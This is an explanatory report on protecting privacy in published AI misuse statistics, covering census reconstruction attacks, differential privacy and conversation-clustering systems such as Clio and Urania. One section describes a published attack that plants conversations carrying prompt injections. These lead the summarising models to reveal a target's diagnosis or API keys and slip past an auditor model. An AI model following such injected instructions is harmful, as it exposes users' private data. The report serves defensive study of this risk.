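Suppression leaves the remaining figures exact, but an outsider can exploit a fixed threshold. *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals* (Triedman, Sarathy and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work with Wikipedia's page-view counts. An attacker uses bots to bring an obscure page to one view short of publication in every country, then emails the target a link to it. If the target opens the link, the page appears in the data for the target's country. If a misuse table suppressed counts below five, an attacker could open four accounts in Malta and get them all flagged for hacking. If the entry then appeared, somebody else there must have been flagged too.

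Rounding to the nearest ten would hide the successful appeal that cut Malta's fraud count from 37 to 36, since both round to 40. But if the count had dropped from 35 to 34, the published figure would have fallen from 40 to 30, and anyone who knew that only one account had changed could work out both true counts. Published ranges change less often, but they also hide real changes. Ireland's hacking count could rise from 141 to 400 accounts and still be published as 100–499.

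With noise, the larger figures stay close to the truth, and readers can calculate how far off each one is likely to be. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, publishes daily page views by country in two versions, one rounded and one with noise. The rounded version leaves out pages with 1,000 views or fewer and rounds the others up to the next hundred. The noisy version counts only the first ten different pages that each device views in a day and includes any result of 90 or more. Noise therefore lets the foundation publish figures for much less popular pages. The privacy guarantee, according to Ted, is ε = 0.72 for each user's activity on one day, so it weakens for someone who reads the same page daily.

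Noisy figures are harder to use correctly. Triedman and colleagues gave the rounded and noisy versions to 15 people with experience in data science. They found rounding easier to understand, but were better at devising simulations to estimate the error in the noisy data. With both versions, they struggled to work out the error when combining figures. Several wrongly assumed that the noisy data must protect privacy less because it was more useful.

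A developer can also combine methods. OpenAI (2026) describes publishing Signals figures only for sufficiently large groups and adding noise to them as well.

### Why the gravest categories come out worst

Suppose a developer confirms that four accounts worldwide sought help with biological weapons in six months. Suppression removes the figure, rounding to the nearest ten turns it into 0, and reporting a range gives 0–9. Adding noise with ε = 0.5 usually gives a number between −2 and 10. With any of these methods, readers can't tell whether the number has doubled since the previous report, though many would care more about those four accounts than about 10,000 accounts sending spam.

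Better mathematics won't solve this, because a count precise enough to distinguish four accounts from five necessarily reveals a lot about whether the fifth person is in it. To publish the figure to within one account 95% of the time, the developer would need an ε of about 3, and one person's presence could then make a given result 20 times as likely. In NIST's announcement of its final guidelines, co-author Gary Howarth says that small groups stand out more and may need extra noise, which makes their figures even less accurate.

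The closest real parallel may be a dataset on the victims and perpetrators of human trafficking, which Microsoft published with the International Organization for Migration. Ted lists its guarantee as ε = 12 for each victim, a factor of more than 160,000. The dataset contains artificial records modelled on the real ones, so it is far more detailed than a count, but its publishers accepted a formal guarantee this weak even though exposure could be dangerous.

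Noise still has an advantage when a developer wants to publish many small figures. In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, Ted criticizes a US government ban on noise in census statistics and calls suppression and coarsening blunt instruments that work only when the statistics are already coarse and few. The half-yearly totals from Anthropic and OpenAI are coarse and few, so these companies could manage without noise for now. They would have a stronger reason to use it if they published monthly figures by country and type of misuse.

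The developer could wait for a larger count before publishing the biological weapons figure. At four accounts every six months, a single five-year total would be 40 ± 6, but it would arrive too late to warn anyone. Merging the category with chemical and nuclear weapons would also give a larger count, but readers couldn't tell which of the three was growing.

The developer could also publish the exact worldwide figure, without a country or month, beside a noisy table of everything else. NIST's draft allows this. The table's privacy guarantee would still hold, but it wouldn't cover the exact figure, so the developer would have to judge separately whether anyone could connect those four accounts to a person.

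## What did the US census learn about protecting published tables?

The US Census Bureau has tried most of these methods on real tables, and outsiders have attacked the results, tested them and sued over them. The tables describe everyone in the country, down to the census block, which is often one city block and may have a single resident. A federal law, Title 13, forbids the bureau to reveal anyone's answers. But the bureau can't leave out much, because states use the tables to draw voting districts and governments use them to share out money.

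### Swapping in the 2010 census

From 1990 to 2010 the Census Bureau relied mainly on swapping. It picked out households that were easy to recognize, such as the only Asian family on a block, and exchanged some of their records with those of households elsewhere in the same state. In 2010 the households in each pair matched in number of adults and number of children, so each block kept its true counts of both. The bureau calculated its tables from the altered records, which might place the Asian family in another town.

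The Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of Population and Housing Disclosure Avoidance* describes these protections as noise, which the bureau has added since 1990. Few readers noticed the noise, because every figure looked exact and the bureau kept secret the share of households it swapped between places. Anyone who isolated one household in the tables couldn't be sure that it really lived there, but the record was probably genuine because the bureau left most households where they were.

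### Rebuilding 308 million records

The Census Bureau published more than 150 billion figures from the 2010 census, many of them for single blocks. Suppose a block has seven residents, and its table of Asian residents by sex and age shows a count of 1 for women aged 30 to 34. That count is already a record of one person, and a table of exact ages for the surrounding area might narrow her age to 32.

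The records in most blocks are harder to work out, so the bureau's researchers treated each published count as an equation and used software to search for a list of people that satisfied all of them. They were using a whole country's data to test the general result that enough accurate counts make it possible to reconstruct the records behind them.

John Abowd, then the bureau's chief scientist, presented the first results in 2019. The software had produced a record for every person counted, with their block, sex, age, race and Hispanic origin. The researchers then searched commercial databases for people with the same block, sex and age, and added their names to the records. They checked the named records against the confidential census file.

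| Result | Reported | People | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt record exactly right | 2019 | 142 million | 46% |
| Right if age may be off by one year | 2019 | 219 million | 71% |
| Name attached from commercial data | 2019 | 138 million | 45% |
| Name and record confirmed as correct | 2019 | 52 million | 17% |
| Confirmed, using the bureau's own names and ages | 2021 | 179 million | 58% |
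| Living in blocks where only one set of records fits the tables | 2023 | 97 million | 31% |

Abowd gave the 58% figure in a court declaration. It is an upper limit because it assumes the attacker's list of names, addresses and ages is as good as the bureau's. The 17% figure depends on the quality of the commercial data available in 2010.

The last row comes from a fuller account by Abowd and colleagues, *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why* (2023). They used the age bands in the block tables instead of exact ages, and found that at least 79.9% of the rebuilt records had to match the file used to make the tables on all five details. In 70% of blocks, only one set of records was possible, and an outsider could verify this from the published tables alone. These blocks are mostly small, so they contain only 31% of the population.

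### Were the matches luck?

In the 2019 experiment, 62% of the names the researchers attached were wrong, and an outsider would have had no obvious way to tell which. In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022), Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, population researchers at the University of Minnesota, raised the more basic objection that the bureau hadn't checked how many records it would have matched by guessing. They compared this to a clinical trial without a control group.

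Random guesses about who lives on a block are right surprisingly often. About one American in 150 is a woman of 32, so a block of 100 people has nearly a 50% chance of containing at least one. Ruggles and Van Riper filled simulated blocks with random people and found that about 53% of them matched somebody's age and sex. If they also gave everyone the block's most common race and ethnicity, they expected about 41% to match on all four details, close to the 46% the bureau had reported after solving billions of equations.

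This is a good objection to the 46%, most of which could have come from chance. It works less well against the later results. Assuming that every resident is of the block's most common race gives the wrong answer for everyone who isn't, and the tables are most likely to expose those people. Abowd and colleagues studied 3.4 million of them who lived in perfectly rebuilt blocks and were also unique in their block by age and sex, and could infer their reported race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy.

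An independent team reached a similar conclusion in *Confidence-ranked reconstruction of census microdata from published statistics* (2023). Travis Dick, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues compared their attack with guesses based on the general population. The attack did much better, so it was using information from the published tables. It could also rank the reconstructed records by how likely they were to be real, which lets an attacker discard many of the wrong ones.

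### From the nation down to the block

For the 2020 census, the bureau switched to differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any published result. According to Ted, the bureau tried several alternatives and chose the one that kept the tables most useful while preventing the attack.

The bureau's software, the TopDown Algorithm, counted people by characteristics such as race, Hispanic origin and voting age. It made separate counts for the nation, states, counties, tracts, block groups and blocks, and added new noise at each level. If the bureau had added noise only to the blocks, the errors would have accumulated when the blocks were added together. For example, an error of ±6 in each of 10,000 blocks becomes about ±600 in their total.

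Some of the noisy counts were negative, and the counts for a state's counties didn't add up to the count for the state. The software corrected this by working from the nation down. It first found the table of non-negative whole numbers closest to the noisy national counts. It then divided that table among the states, staying as close as possible to the noisy state counts, and did the same at each smaller level of geography down to the blocks.

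The bureau kept a few figures exact, including each state's total population, which determines its number of seats in the House of Representatives, and the number of housing units in each block. It added noise to the populations of towns and blocks, which swapping had left unchanged.

Removing negative numbers introduces its own error. In the invented example below, all 40 Native American residents of an area live in one of its five blocks, and the software has already fixed the area's total at 40.

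| | Block A | Block B | Block C | Block D | Block E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True count | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| With noise | 40 | −4 | 3 | −2 | 3 | 40 |
| After correction | 38 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 40 |

Raising the two negative counts to zero adds six people, so the software has to take six away elsewhere. It takes two from each of the other blocks. Block A loses two real residents, even though its noisy count happened to be right, and two blocks gain a resident who doesn't exist. Across many areas, corrections like this move people from places where a group is concentrated to places where it is rare.

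The bureau published test versions in April 2021 with ε values of 4.5 and 12.2. After complaints about accuracy, it used 19.61 for the final redistricting data, with 17.14 for data on people and 2.47 for data on housing. An ε of 17.14 allows one person's data to make a result about 28 million times as likely, so the formal guarantee is very weak. Ted defends the bureau's settings as chosen to make the data as useful as possible at an acceptable level of protection. Better evidence for that protection comes from experiments by Abowd and colleagues, who found that the 2020 method defended against attacks based on rebuilding records.

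### Small places and the lawsuits

An early test of the system on 2010 data gave Kalawao County in Hawaii 716 residents instead of 90, as Gus Wezerek and David Van Riper reported in the *New York Times* in February 2020. The bureau improved the software before the real release, but in July 2021 its acting director, Ron Jarmin, warned users that some blocks would still appear to contain children living without adults, or people living underwater. The bureau advised users to combine blocks into larger areas, where the errors matter less.

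The independent tests differ on how much harm this did. *The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting* (2021), by Christopher Kenny, Shiro Kuriwaki and colleagues, found that the April test data undercounted racially and politically mixed precincts, and that districts drawn from it would probably violate the requirement for equal populations. The researchers could also still predict individuals' race accurately. Differential privacy doesn't prevent every inference about a person, so this isn't necessarily a failure. *Census TopDown* (2021), by Aloni Cohen, Moon Duchin and colleagues, was more reassuring. Using reconstructed data for Texas, the team could still draw districts with acceptably equal populations and detect racially polarized voting, which courts look for in voting-rights cases.

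Kenny and colleagues later compared the 2020 method with swapping in *Evaluating bias and noise induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's privacy protection methods* (2024) and found the two about equally accurate. The errors were generally no larger than those from other causes, such as the census missing people, but they could be substantial in places with few residents. Before the corrections, the counts were too noisy to use directly, especially for Hispanic and multiracial people, so the corrections that cause the bias also remove a great deal of error.

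Alabama sued in March 2021 to block the new method, and 16 other states supported the lawsuit. Alabama eventually dropped the case, and states used the noisy data to draw their districts.

America First Legal, a group co-founded by Stephen Miller, President Trump's deputy chief of staff, sued in 2025 to force the release of new 2020 results. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* points out that the state populations contained no noise. Judges ruled that the group had sued too late, and 404 Media reports that it refiled in February 2026. The new version still challenges another statistical technique from the 2020 census. Two motions to dismiss the case were pending in June, according to Beecher Local's *Census Bureau plans 2030 count as 2020 lawsuit continues* (2026).

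The Census Bureau had planned to use noise again for the 2030 census. Its *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* describes a working group that compared ten methods, including suppression, rounding, synthetic data and three kinds of swapping. The group agreed that noise with a formal privacy guarantee was the best way to protect population counts for census blocks. The page now has a notice that its information is no longer current.

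### The ban on noise

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order known as DAO 216-26, took effect on June 4, 2026. It covers the department's Census Bureau and Bureau of Economic Analysis. The order bars noise from every statistical product and makes coarsening the preferred method. The agencies may use suppression only as a last resort, when a law prohibits coarsening or coarsening would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usefulness. The order doesn't override other laws, so Title 13 still applies.

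The order defines noise as random values added to a dataset. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* interprets this to include swapping and synthetic data, so the bureau can't return to its 2010 method either. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) reports officials' warning that the last redistricting file without noise dates from 1980. That file had less detail on race, no count of people old enough to vote, and block figures for only some areas.

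The bureau still allows two methods that use randomness, random subsampling and probabilistic rounding. With subsampling, it publishes figures from only part of the data. With probabilistic rounding, a count of 12 might become 10 four times out of five and 20 the rest of the time, so that the results average 12. Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, adds that the bureau has ruled out this kind of rounding for the 2030 census and must approve its use in each other product. Synthetic data also remains available for purposes such as testing code.

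The order applies only to new products, so the bureau doesn't have to withdraw the 2020 tables. It can also keep using internal files that already contain noise, as long as it adds no more. A set of employment statistics will keep its noise for now because about a dozen states require noise in their data-sharing agreements. Most economic indicators already rely on suppression and will continue to.

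### Releases since June

The first major survey affected was the American Community Survey, which asks a sample of households about subjects such as income, education and commuting. On August 4 the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it had no release date for the 2025 one-year estimates because it was still looking for methods that complied with the order. A month later The Census Project (2026), a coalition of over 800 organizations, asked the commerce secretary to resolve the delay.

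The estimates came out on October 29. Census State Data Centers (2026) shared an announcement describing them as the survey's first release under the new policy. They were a fairly easy test of the new methods because the main tables cover only areas with at least 65,000 people, and a smaller set covers areas with at least 20,000. The five-year estimates will be a harder test because they cover much smaller places. On December 4 the Census Bureau said it was working towards releasing them in January 2027.

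Even those won't show the full effect of the ban. The bureau had already protected four of the file's five years of data with the old methods, and it doesn't expect a five-year file without any noise until the 2029 edition. For the 2030 census, it plans to publish demonstration data in mid-to-late 2027 and use the public's comments to make its decisions in 2028. A new administration could revoke the order before the count, but by then the bureau would have spent part of its preparation time on a different system.

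### The argument over accuracy

The department's spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in its statistics, but gave no examples when asked. Bureau officials argued at a statistics conference in August that noise is hard to explain to users, while coarsening and suppression leave visible gaps that users can take into account.

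That complaint is fair for swapping, because the bureau never disclosed how much data it swapped. It is weaker for the 2020 system, whose code and settings are public, although the corrections still make it hard for a user to calculate the error in a particular town.

The officials also said that the balance between accuracy, detail and confidentiality is a policy decision. Hart, who heads the Data Foundation, a research group on government data, told them that the same was true of ε, which the bureau had long presented as a technical matter. Setting ε meant deciding how much risk to accept in exchange for accurate redistricting data, and statisticians have no special authority over that decision. Several people in the audience replied that the order dictates methods as well as setting a priority.

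*Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026), by APDU, an association of people who use public data, disputes that the ban will make figures more accurate. Rounding also changes figures, and APDU says newer methods are often more accurate. It expects rural areas to lose the most. In Kansas, for example, 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 residents, and the bureau may struggle to publish even county-level figures for them. APDU says some critics of the 2020 method also oppose the ban.

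Abowd and colleagues found that partially suppressing the 2010 data gave only partial protection against rebuilding records, yet made the tables useless for drawing districts under the Voting Rights Act. Abowd now expects coarsening to drastically reduce the detail in redistricting data, and told NPR that most mapmakers would probably find the result unusable.

The bureau could instead publish detailed tables without enough protection. Ted argues that this would make attacks trivial, because equations built from exact figures are much easier to solve than those built from noisy ones. Officials say they still consider it unacceptable for records to be rebuilt and re-identified. If they keep to that, the public will lose detail. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) reports that officials conceded the ban will make some data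 impossible to publish. Hart says they have left questions unanswered, including how to assess risk under coarsening and suppression.

Critics also distrust the motive for the order. PAA's *Statement on Commerce’s Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), issued by five research and data organizations, objects to the lack of transparency. Jarosz and colleagues say that leaked plans for the 2030 census cite the order as a reason to drop race and ethnicity from the main form. Ted calls it an open secret that political operatives used to rebuild census records to draw favourable districts, and suspects that this explains the political interest. He offers no evidence, and allows that the department may simply find the trade-off annoying.

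### What AI developers can take from this

The order doesn't apply to AI companies, so they can still add noise to their tables. The mistake behind the 2010 tables is more relevant to them. The bureau had stricter rules for releasing individual records than for releasing tables, because it assumed that combining people's records into totals hid their identities. A developer that removes names from conversations before sharing them with researchers could likewise assume that a detailed table of flagged accounts doesn't expose anyone.

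It could check by attacking its own table before publication, as the bureau eventually did, and comparing the results with guesswork. In the March table, a reader who guesses that every flagged account in Malta was flagged for fraud will be right for 37 of the 52. An attack with the same overall accuracy may not have extracted anything from the details. But if it also identifies the people among the other 15, who were flagged for hacking or violent threats, the table is exposing them.

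Much of the trouble with the 2020 data came from requirements that don't apply to a misuse table. No law requires the count of banned accounts in Malta to be exact, and no legislature uses it to allocate seats. A developer can publish a count of −2 with an explanation, and its country counts don't have to add up to an exact worldwide total. If it required both non-negative counts and an exact total, it would shift accounts from large entries to small ones, as the census software did.

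A misuse table can also tolerate more noise than a census. An error of six accounts rarely matters to someone who wants to know whether fraud is rising, and it is probably small beside the number of cases the monitor missed. Unlike a census, which tries to count everyone, a misuse table covers only people who chose to use the product and whose accounts the monitor flagged. Removing the noise wouldn't make it a better measure of misuse. A developer could therefore choose a much smaller ε than the bureau's 17.14. At 0.5 per half-yearly table, the cumulative ε for a user who appeared in every table would take about 17 years to reach the bureau's figure.

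The stronger protection is worth having because a misuse table is more sensitive than a census table. Everybody is supposed to be in the census, so learning that a neighbour is in it reveals nothing, but learning that someone is in a misuse table is damaging even without further details. Attackers would find it harder to name people in bulk than with the census, because commercial databases cover most US residents and there is no comparable public list of a chatbot's users. The more likely threat is an employer or former partner who already suspects a particular person.

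Wrong matches also do more damage with misuse data than with census data. When the bureau's researchers attached the wrong name to a census record, the worst outcome for the person named would usually have been a mistake about their race or age. A wrong match in misuse data could lead an employer to believe that an innocent employee had used a chatbot for fraud. A developer therefore shouldn't be very reassured to find that most attempts to identify its users would fail.

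## Can written summaries of private conversations be published safely?

A table of flagged accounts can count only the kinds of misuse that the developer already has a category for. To find others, a developer can have a model group similar conversations and write a short description of each group, called a cluster summary. Anthropic's system found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them.

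A count can't describe an operation like that, but a cluster summary is harder to protect because a sentence can include a name, an illness or a small company's plans.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) introduced Anthropic's system. Anthropic has since renamed it Anthropic Insights and released the results of three outside studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations (*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026).

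### From a conversation to a cluster summary

Suppose a user asks Claude to write emails telling pensioners in Valletta that they are owed a tax refund. A small model first reads the conversation and writes a one- or two-sentence note answering a fixed question, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions are to leave out names, places and other identifying details, so the note might mention emails about a tax refund but not Valletta.

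Software then converts each note into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, and a standard algorithm called k-means groups the notes whose numbers are close together. The system drops groups with too few conversations or accounts, although the current version merges some small groups instead.

A larger model reads a random sample of 50 notes from each remaining group, along with 50 similar notes from outside it for contrast. It then writes a title and a two-sentence description of the group without seeing the conversations. Another model rates each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and the system removes those rated 1 or 2. A description rated 3 might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. In 2024, processing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49.

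Tamkin and colleagues thought differential privacy would be difficult to apply to free text, so they relied on four layers of protection: the instructions for the notes, the minimum group size, the instructions for the descriptions, and the auditor. To test these layers, they had the auditor rate the material from 5,000 conversations at each stage. It found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations and 1.5% of the notes. It rated almost every cluster summary 5 and none 3 or below. In a separate test, the auditor correctly judged 98% of 1,237 descriptions, roughly half of which contained invented private details such as names and addresses.

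These tests suggest that the system rarely leaks obvious identifiers from ordinary conversations. But nobody in the tests was trying to extract information, and the auditor that graded the results is also the system's last layer of protection. If it can't recognize a certain kind of leak, it will fail both to block that leak and to count it in the test results.

Anthropic's safety staff investigate with a less protected version of the summaries, which has no minimum group size or audit, and a few authorized people can trace a group back to individual accounts. A developer therefore can't simply publish the summaries its investigators use. Tamkin and colleagues also kept the number of groups secret, because people could use it to work out how much coordinated abuse would go unnoticed. Even the investigators' version only reveals patterns that recur across many conversations, so it isn't useful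 for detecting a single case of extreme misuse.

Cluster summaries are also a poor measure of how common misuse is. Anthropic warns that they tend to exaggerate. For example, a summary might describe ordinary legal help as "uncredentialed legal advice". The instructions for naming groups also slightly favour names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and two runs on the same conversations produce different groups. If a group labelled as fraud doubles in size between two reports, the increase may come from how the conversations were grouped rather than from a change in what users did.

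### An attack with planted conversations

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed how an outsider could defeat all four layers at once. The paper, first posted in March 2026, is due to appear at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The attacker wants to know what illness a particular person discussed with a chatbot, and already knows the person's age, gender and one symptom. The attacker also has a list of diseases the person might have, can read the published summaries, and knows which models the system uses and the minimum group size.

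An attacker uses a few accounts to plant conversations that resemble the one the target probably had. If the minimum group size is 50, the attacker plants 49. If the system groups the target's conversation with them, the group reaches 50 and the system publishes a description of it. Otherwise, the group stays below the minimum and no description appears. The minimum is supposed to hide each person among many others, but here the attacker wrote all the other conversations. The same trick applies to Wikipedia's page-view threshold.

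The planted conversations also contain prompt injections, which are hidden instructions to the models that write the notes and descriptions. These instructions lead the models to include the diagnosis in the published description.

Annamalai and colleagues tested this on their own copy of Clio, not on Anthropic's live system. They took 1,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and added one target conversation at a time. Claude had written the 100 target conversations from artificial patient records covering 47 diseases. They ran the copy with four families of models, and the attacker could name a disease only if it found one in a matching description.

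| Models used in the copy of Clio | Targets for which the attacker named a disease | Correct when named | Correct by guessing from age, gender and symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98% | 20% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% | 16% |
| Llama | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% | 24% |

The last column covers the same targets as the column before it. With Qwen, extraction succeeded in up to 65% of medical chats at nearly 100% precision, which is the result given in the paper's summary. The figure was 17% with Claude, the model Clio's instructions were written for. Even the 17% rate is serious, because an attacker who found a diagnosis could be sure it was right.

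The first layer had already let much of the information through. A Claude model left the disease in 49% of its notes on the target conversations and the gender in 53%. The last layer, an auditor, didn't help either. In a related test where the attacker knew five symptoms, 163 descriptions across the four model families revealed the disease. The auditor rated none of them as a privacy violation and gave more than half of them the top score, on the grounds that they contained no names and that age and gender are common details.

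The attacker already knows who the 47-year-old man with a cough is, so a description that names his disease reveals the only detail the attacker needs. The auditor's reasoning applies only to strangers, since most people couldn't identify the man from that description. Tamkin and colleagues measured 98% accuracy on examples with private details added to the text, so their result is weak evidence about this kind of leak.

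A disguised version of the attack makes the description look like a request for help with an unrelated research paper. Only about 15% of these descriptions still mentioned the target's age, gender or symptoms when the system used Claude models, and the attack worked almost as often as before. Annamalai and colleagues also adapted the attack to steal API keys, which are passwords for software services, from coding conversations. It recovered 56% of the keys with Claude models, though the invented users had asked the chatbot to reproduce them exactly.

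The attack succeeds much less often as the number of conversations grows. With Claude models and five known symptoms, it succeeded for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. A larger sample is divided into more groups, so the target's conversation is less likely to be grouped with the planted ones. At 100,000, the attacker was still right every time, but that result is based on only two of the 100 targets.

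An attacker who doesn't know the minimum group size can plant more conversations to be sure of reaching it, but planting too many makes the target's note less likely to be included in the description. The model that writes the description is given only 50 notes from each group, so if the attacker plants 1,000 conversations, the target's note has about a 5% chance of being one of the 50.

### What the audit at Imperial College tested

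Before the August 2026 release, Anthropic wrote a threat model describing the attacks that the published data should withstand. Anthropic considered both disclosures about an identifiable person, small group or organization and any link between a named person and their use of Claude harmful. The imagined attacker is competent and motivated, knows exactly how the system works, and can use any public source and the most capable AI models.

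Anthropic gave this document and the cluster summaries to researchers at Imperial College London, along with $1,000 in Claude credits and an offer of more. The researchers had two weeks to identify a user or cause one of the other harms, and they failed. But they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project, because the group's description kept some of the project's distinctive wording.

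Anthropic doesn't consider this a violation, since many unrelated people use the project and the link exposes none of them. The link is still useful evidence that specific wording can survive every layer, including staff review of each description before release. Anthropic plans to change how the system writes descriptions to keep less of this wording, and to try the researchers' linking method on future releases.

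The audit is good evidence that a stranger would struggle to identify anyone from the August summaries. It is weaker evidence that someone who knows the user would struggle, because the threat model limits the attacker to information that a member of the public could reasonably obtain. A former partner, for example, may know about symptoms that appear nowhere online. The researchers also worked only with finished summaries, so they couldn't test what happens when an attacker plants conversations beforehand.

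### Could an attacker plant enough conversations?

Anthropic judged that an attacker could plant conversations, but that doing so would be far too difficult for the likely reward. It announces the dates of a study's sample only afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to plant conversations or what question the study would ask. The conversations would also have to be picked at random from a very large amount of traffic, group tightly enough to meet the minimum, and get past the auditor and the human reviewers.

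Sampling is probably the attacker's biggest obstacle. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, the attacker would have to plant about 49,000 to get 49 into the sample. The target's conversation would also have only a one in 1,000 chance of being included, no matter how many the attacker planted.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that once the system is open to outside researchers, a dishonest researcher, or someone who knows one, could learn a study's design in advance and plant conversations to suit it. Anthropic's threat model covers an outsider who plants conversations and a researcher who designs a malicious study, but not one person who does both. They accept that the number of planted conversations could run into the millions, but cite Anthropic's own threat report of September 2026 as evidence that malicious actors routinely operate on that scale.

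The threat model does have this gap. But even a researcher who knew the dates and the question couldn't ensure that a chosen person's conversation was in the sample. The experiments show that the layers can all fail together once the right conversations are in the data. Neither the experiments nor the Imperial audit shows whether someone could get those conversations into a study like the ones released in August.

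A report on misuse would be easier to attack than a study of general use. A developer might summarize every conversation its monitor flagged in a month, not just a sample. The summaries would then include the target's conversation if it was flagged, and the attacker could add others by deliberately triggering the monitor. If the report covered only one small country, the total might be closer to the 1,000 conversations at which the attack worked best.

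Developers could settle much of this by experiment. Anthropic could ask volunteers to have conversations containing invented secrets, have a second team plant other conversations around them, and check which secrets reached the published summaries. Annamalai and colleagues told the company about the attack. It acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring better filters for the notes and descriptions and tighter access to the system. The researchers doubt that this would be enough, because filters can always miss something and an attacker can disguise the planted text further.

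They also expect other companies' systems to be somewhat vulnerable, though they haven't attacked those systems. OpenAI sorts conversations into fixed categories and publishes results only for groups of at least 100 users. An attacker has fewer options because there is no free text to manipulate, but could still use fake accounts to push a small group over the minimum.

### Summaries that quote users

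Even without an attacker, a developer can leak private information by illustrating a group of conversations with examples. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured this by planting traceable strings, called canaries, in 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics. The canaries included invented email addresses, phone numbers and unusual phrases, and each conversation had a 60% chance of containing one. Software sorted the conversations into 54 groups and described each by quoting typical conversations from it.

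Of the 52 groups that contained canaries, 50 (96%) had at least one in their published description. Only 51 of the 1,835 canaries (under 3%) leaked, because each description quoted only a few conversations. A user's chance of exposure was therefore low, but a reader could find an identifier in almost all of these descriptions.

Mehta then dropped groups with fewer than 25 conversations and had software delete anything that looked like an email address, phone number, postcode or canary. No canaries leaked, but the number of published groups fell 41%, from 54 to 32. The deletion rule included the format of the canaries, so it was bound to do well. Mehta didn't test the two measures separately, so dropping some of the 22 groups may have been unnecessary.

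The test doesn't measure how safe Anthropic's system is, because it detects only exact copies and didn't include summaries written by a language model. It would miss, for example, a description of a developer in a named town who had just launched a company. Still, the test gives AI developers a good reason not to quote users' messages in misuse reports, even when the messages come from large groups.

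### Writing summaries from noisy counts

All these protections depend on a model or a filter recognizing what is private. Liu and colleagues at Google designed Urania so that its privacy guarantee doesn't depend on this. The model that writes the final description receives only a list of keywords chosen with differential privacy, never a conversation or a note.

Urania starts by converting conversations into numbers, as Clio does. It then calculates group centres with added noise and assigns each conversation to the nearest centre. It also adds noise to each group's size and drops the groups whose noisy size is too small. A model then picks up to five keywords, from a fixed list of about 200, for each conversation in a sample from each remaining group. Urania counts how often each keyword was picked, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent keywords. A model uses these keywords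 to write a title and description for the group.

The last step causes no further privacy loss, because anything calculated from protected results alone has the same protection. Even a model that ignored its instructions could reveal a user's diagnosis only if it had received the diagnosis as a keyword, and the noise limits how much one conversation can affect which keywords appear.

The total ε is the sum of the values for the centres, the group sizes and the keyword counts. In the main tests, choosing the keyword list adds another 1. Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio on a public collection of chatbot conversations. The table shows the share of the simplified Clio's topics that Urania also found.

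| Urania's setting | Total ε | Topics found |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | – | 91% |
| Weakest privacy | 17 | 72% |
| | 14 | 46% |
| | 8 | 27% |
| Strongest privacy | 5 | 8% |

Urania's privacy guarantees are weak, even though they make its summaries much less complete. At the strongest setting, one conversation can still make a given result almost 150 times as likely, and Urania misses more than nine topics in ten. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the weakest setting to 300 at the strongest, partly because the noise moved some group centres so far from the data that no conversations were assigned to them.

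Between the first two settings with noise, the number of groups fell by 11% but the share of topics found fell by 36%, so some types of conversation probably disappeared much faster than others. Liu and colleagues couldn't tell which types. If the small and unusual ones disappeared fastest, Urania would be least useful for finding new kinds of misuse.

When a model compared the two systems' descriptions, it picked Urania's 62% to 70% of the time, but both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when the model scored them separately. In one example, a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian. The simplified Clio filed the conversation under Russian language support, while Urania filed it under AI applications and open-source technology. Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would be more likely than the model to notice such a loss of detail.

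Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania, using the list of possible diseases as Urania's keywords. With Claude models, the attacker was right 65% of the time at ε = 50 and 48% at ε = 25, compared with 100% against Clio. An ε of 25 provides almost no formal guarantee, but the noise sometimes put a disease in the description that nobody in the group had, so the attacker could not trust the description. This protection was unreliable, since with Qwen models at ε = 50 the attacker was still right every time.

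Urania's guarantee also covers each conversation, not each person, so it has the same weakness as the per-message guarantee in the first version of OpenAI's Signals.

### Choosing the topics in advance

*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, September 2026) offers a way to protect everything a person wrote. The developer starts with a fixed list of concepts, chosen without using the data it wants to protect, rather than looking for groups. In a misuse report, the concepts might be fake tax refunds, stolen passwords and threats against a partner.

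Software matches each text to a few concepts, three in the main tests, and divides a total weight of at most 1 among them. A message about a fake tax refund that also asks for a password might add 0.6 to a tax scam concept and 0.4 to a password theft concept. To protect all of a user's texts together, the system adds up each person's weights and scales them down if the total exceeds a cap. It then sums each concept's weights across all users, adds noise and keeps the concepts with the highest totals. The cap works like a limit on how many refusals one account can add to a table.

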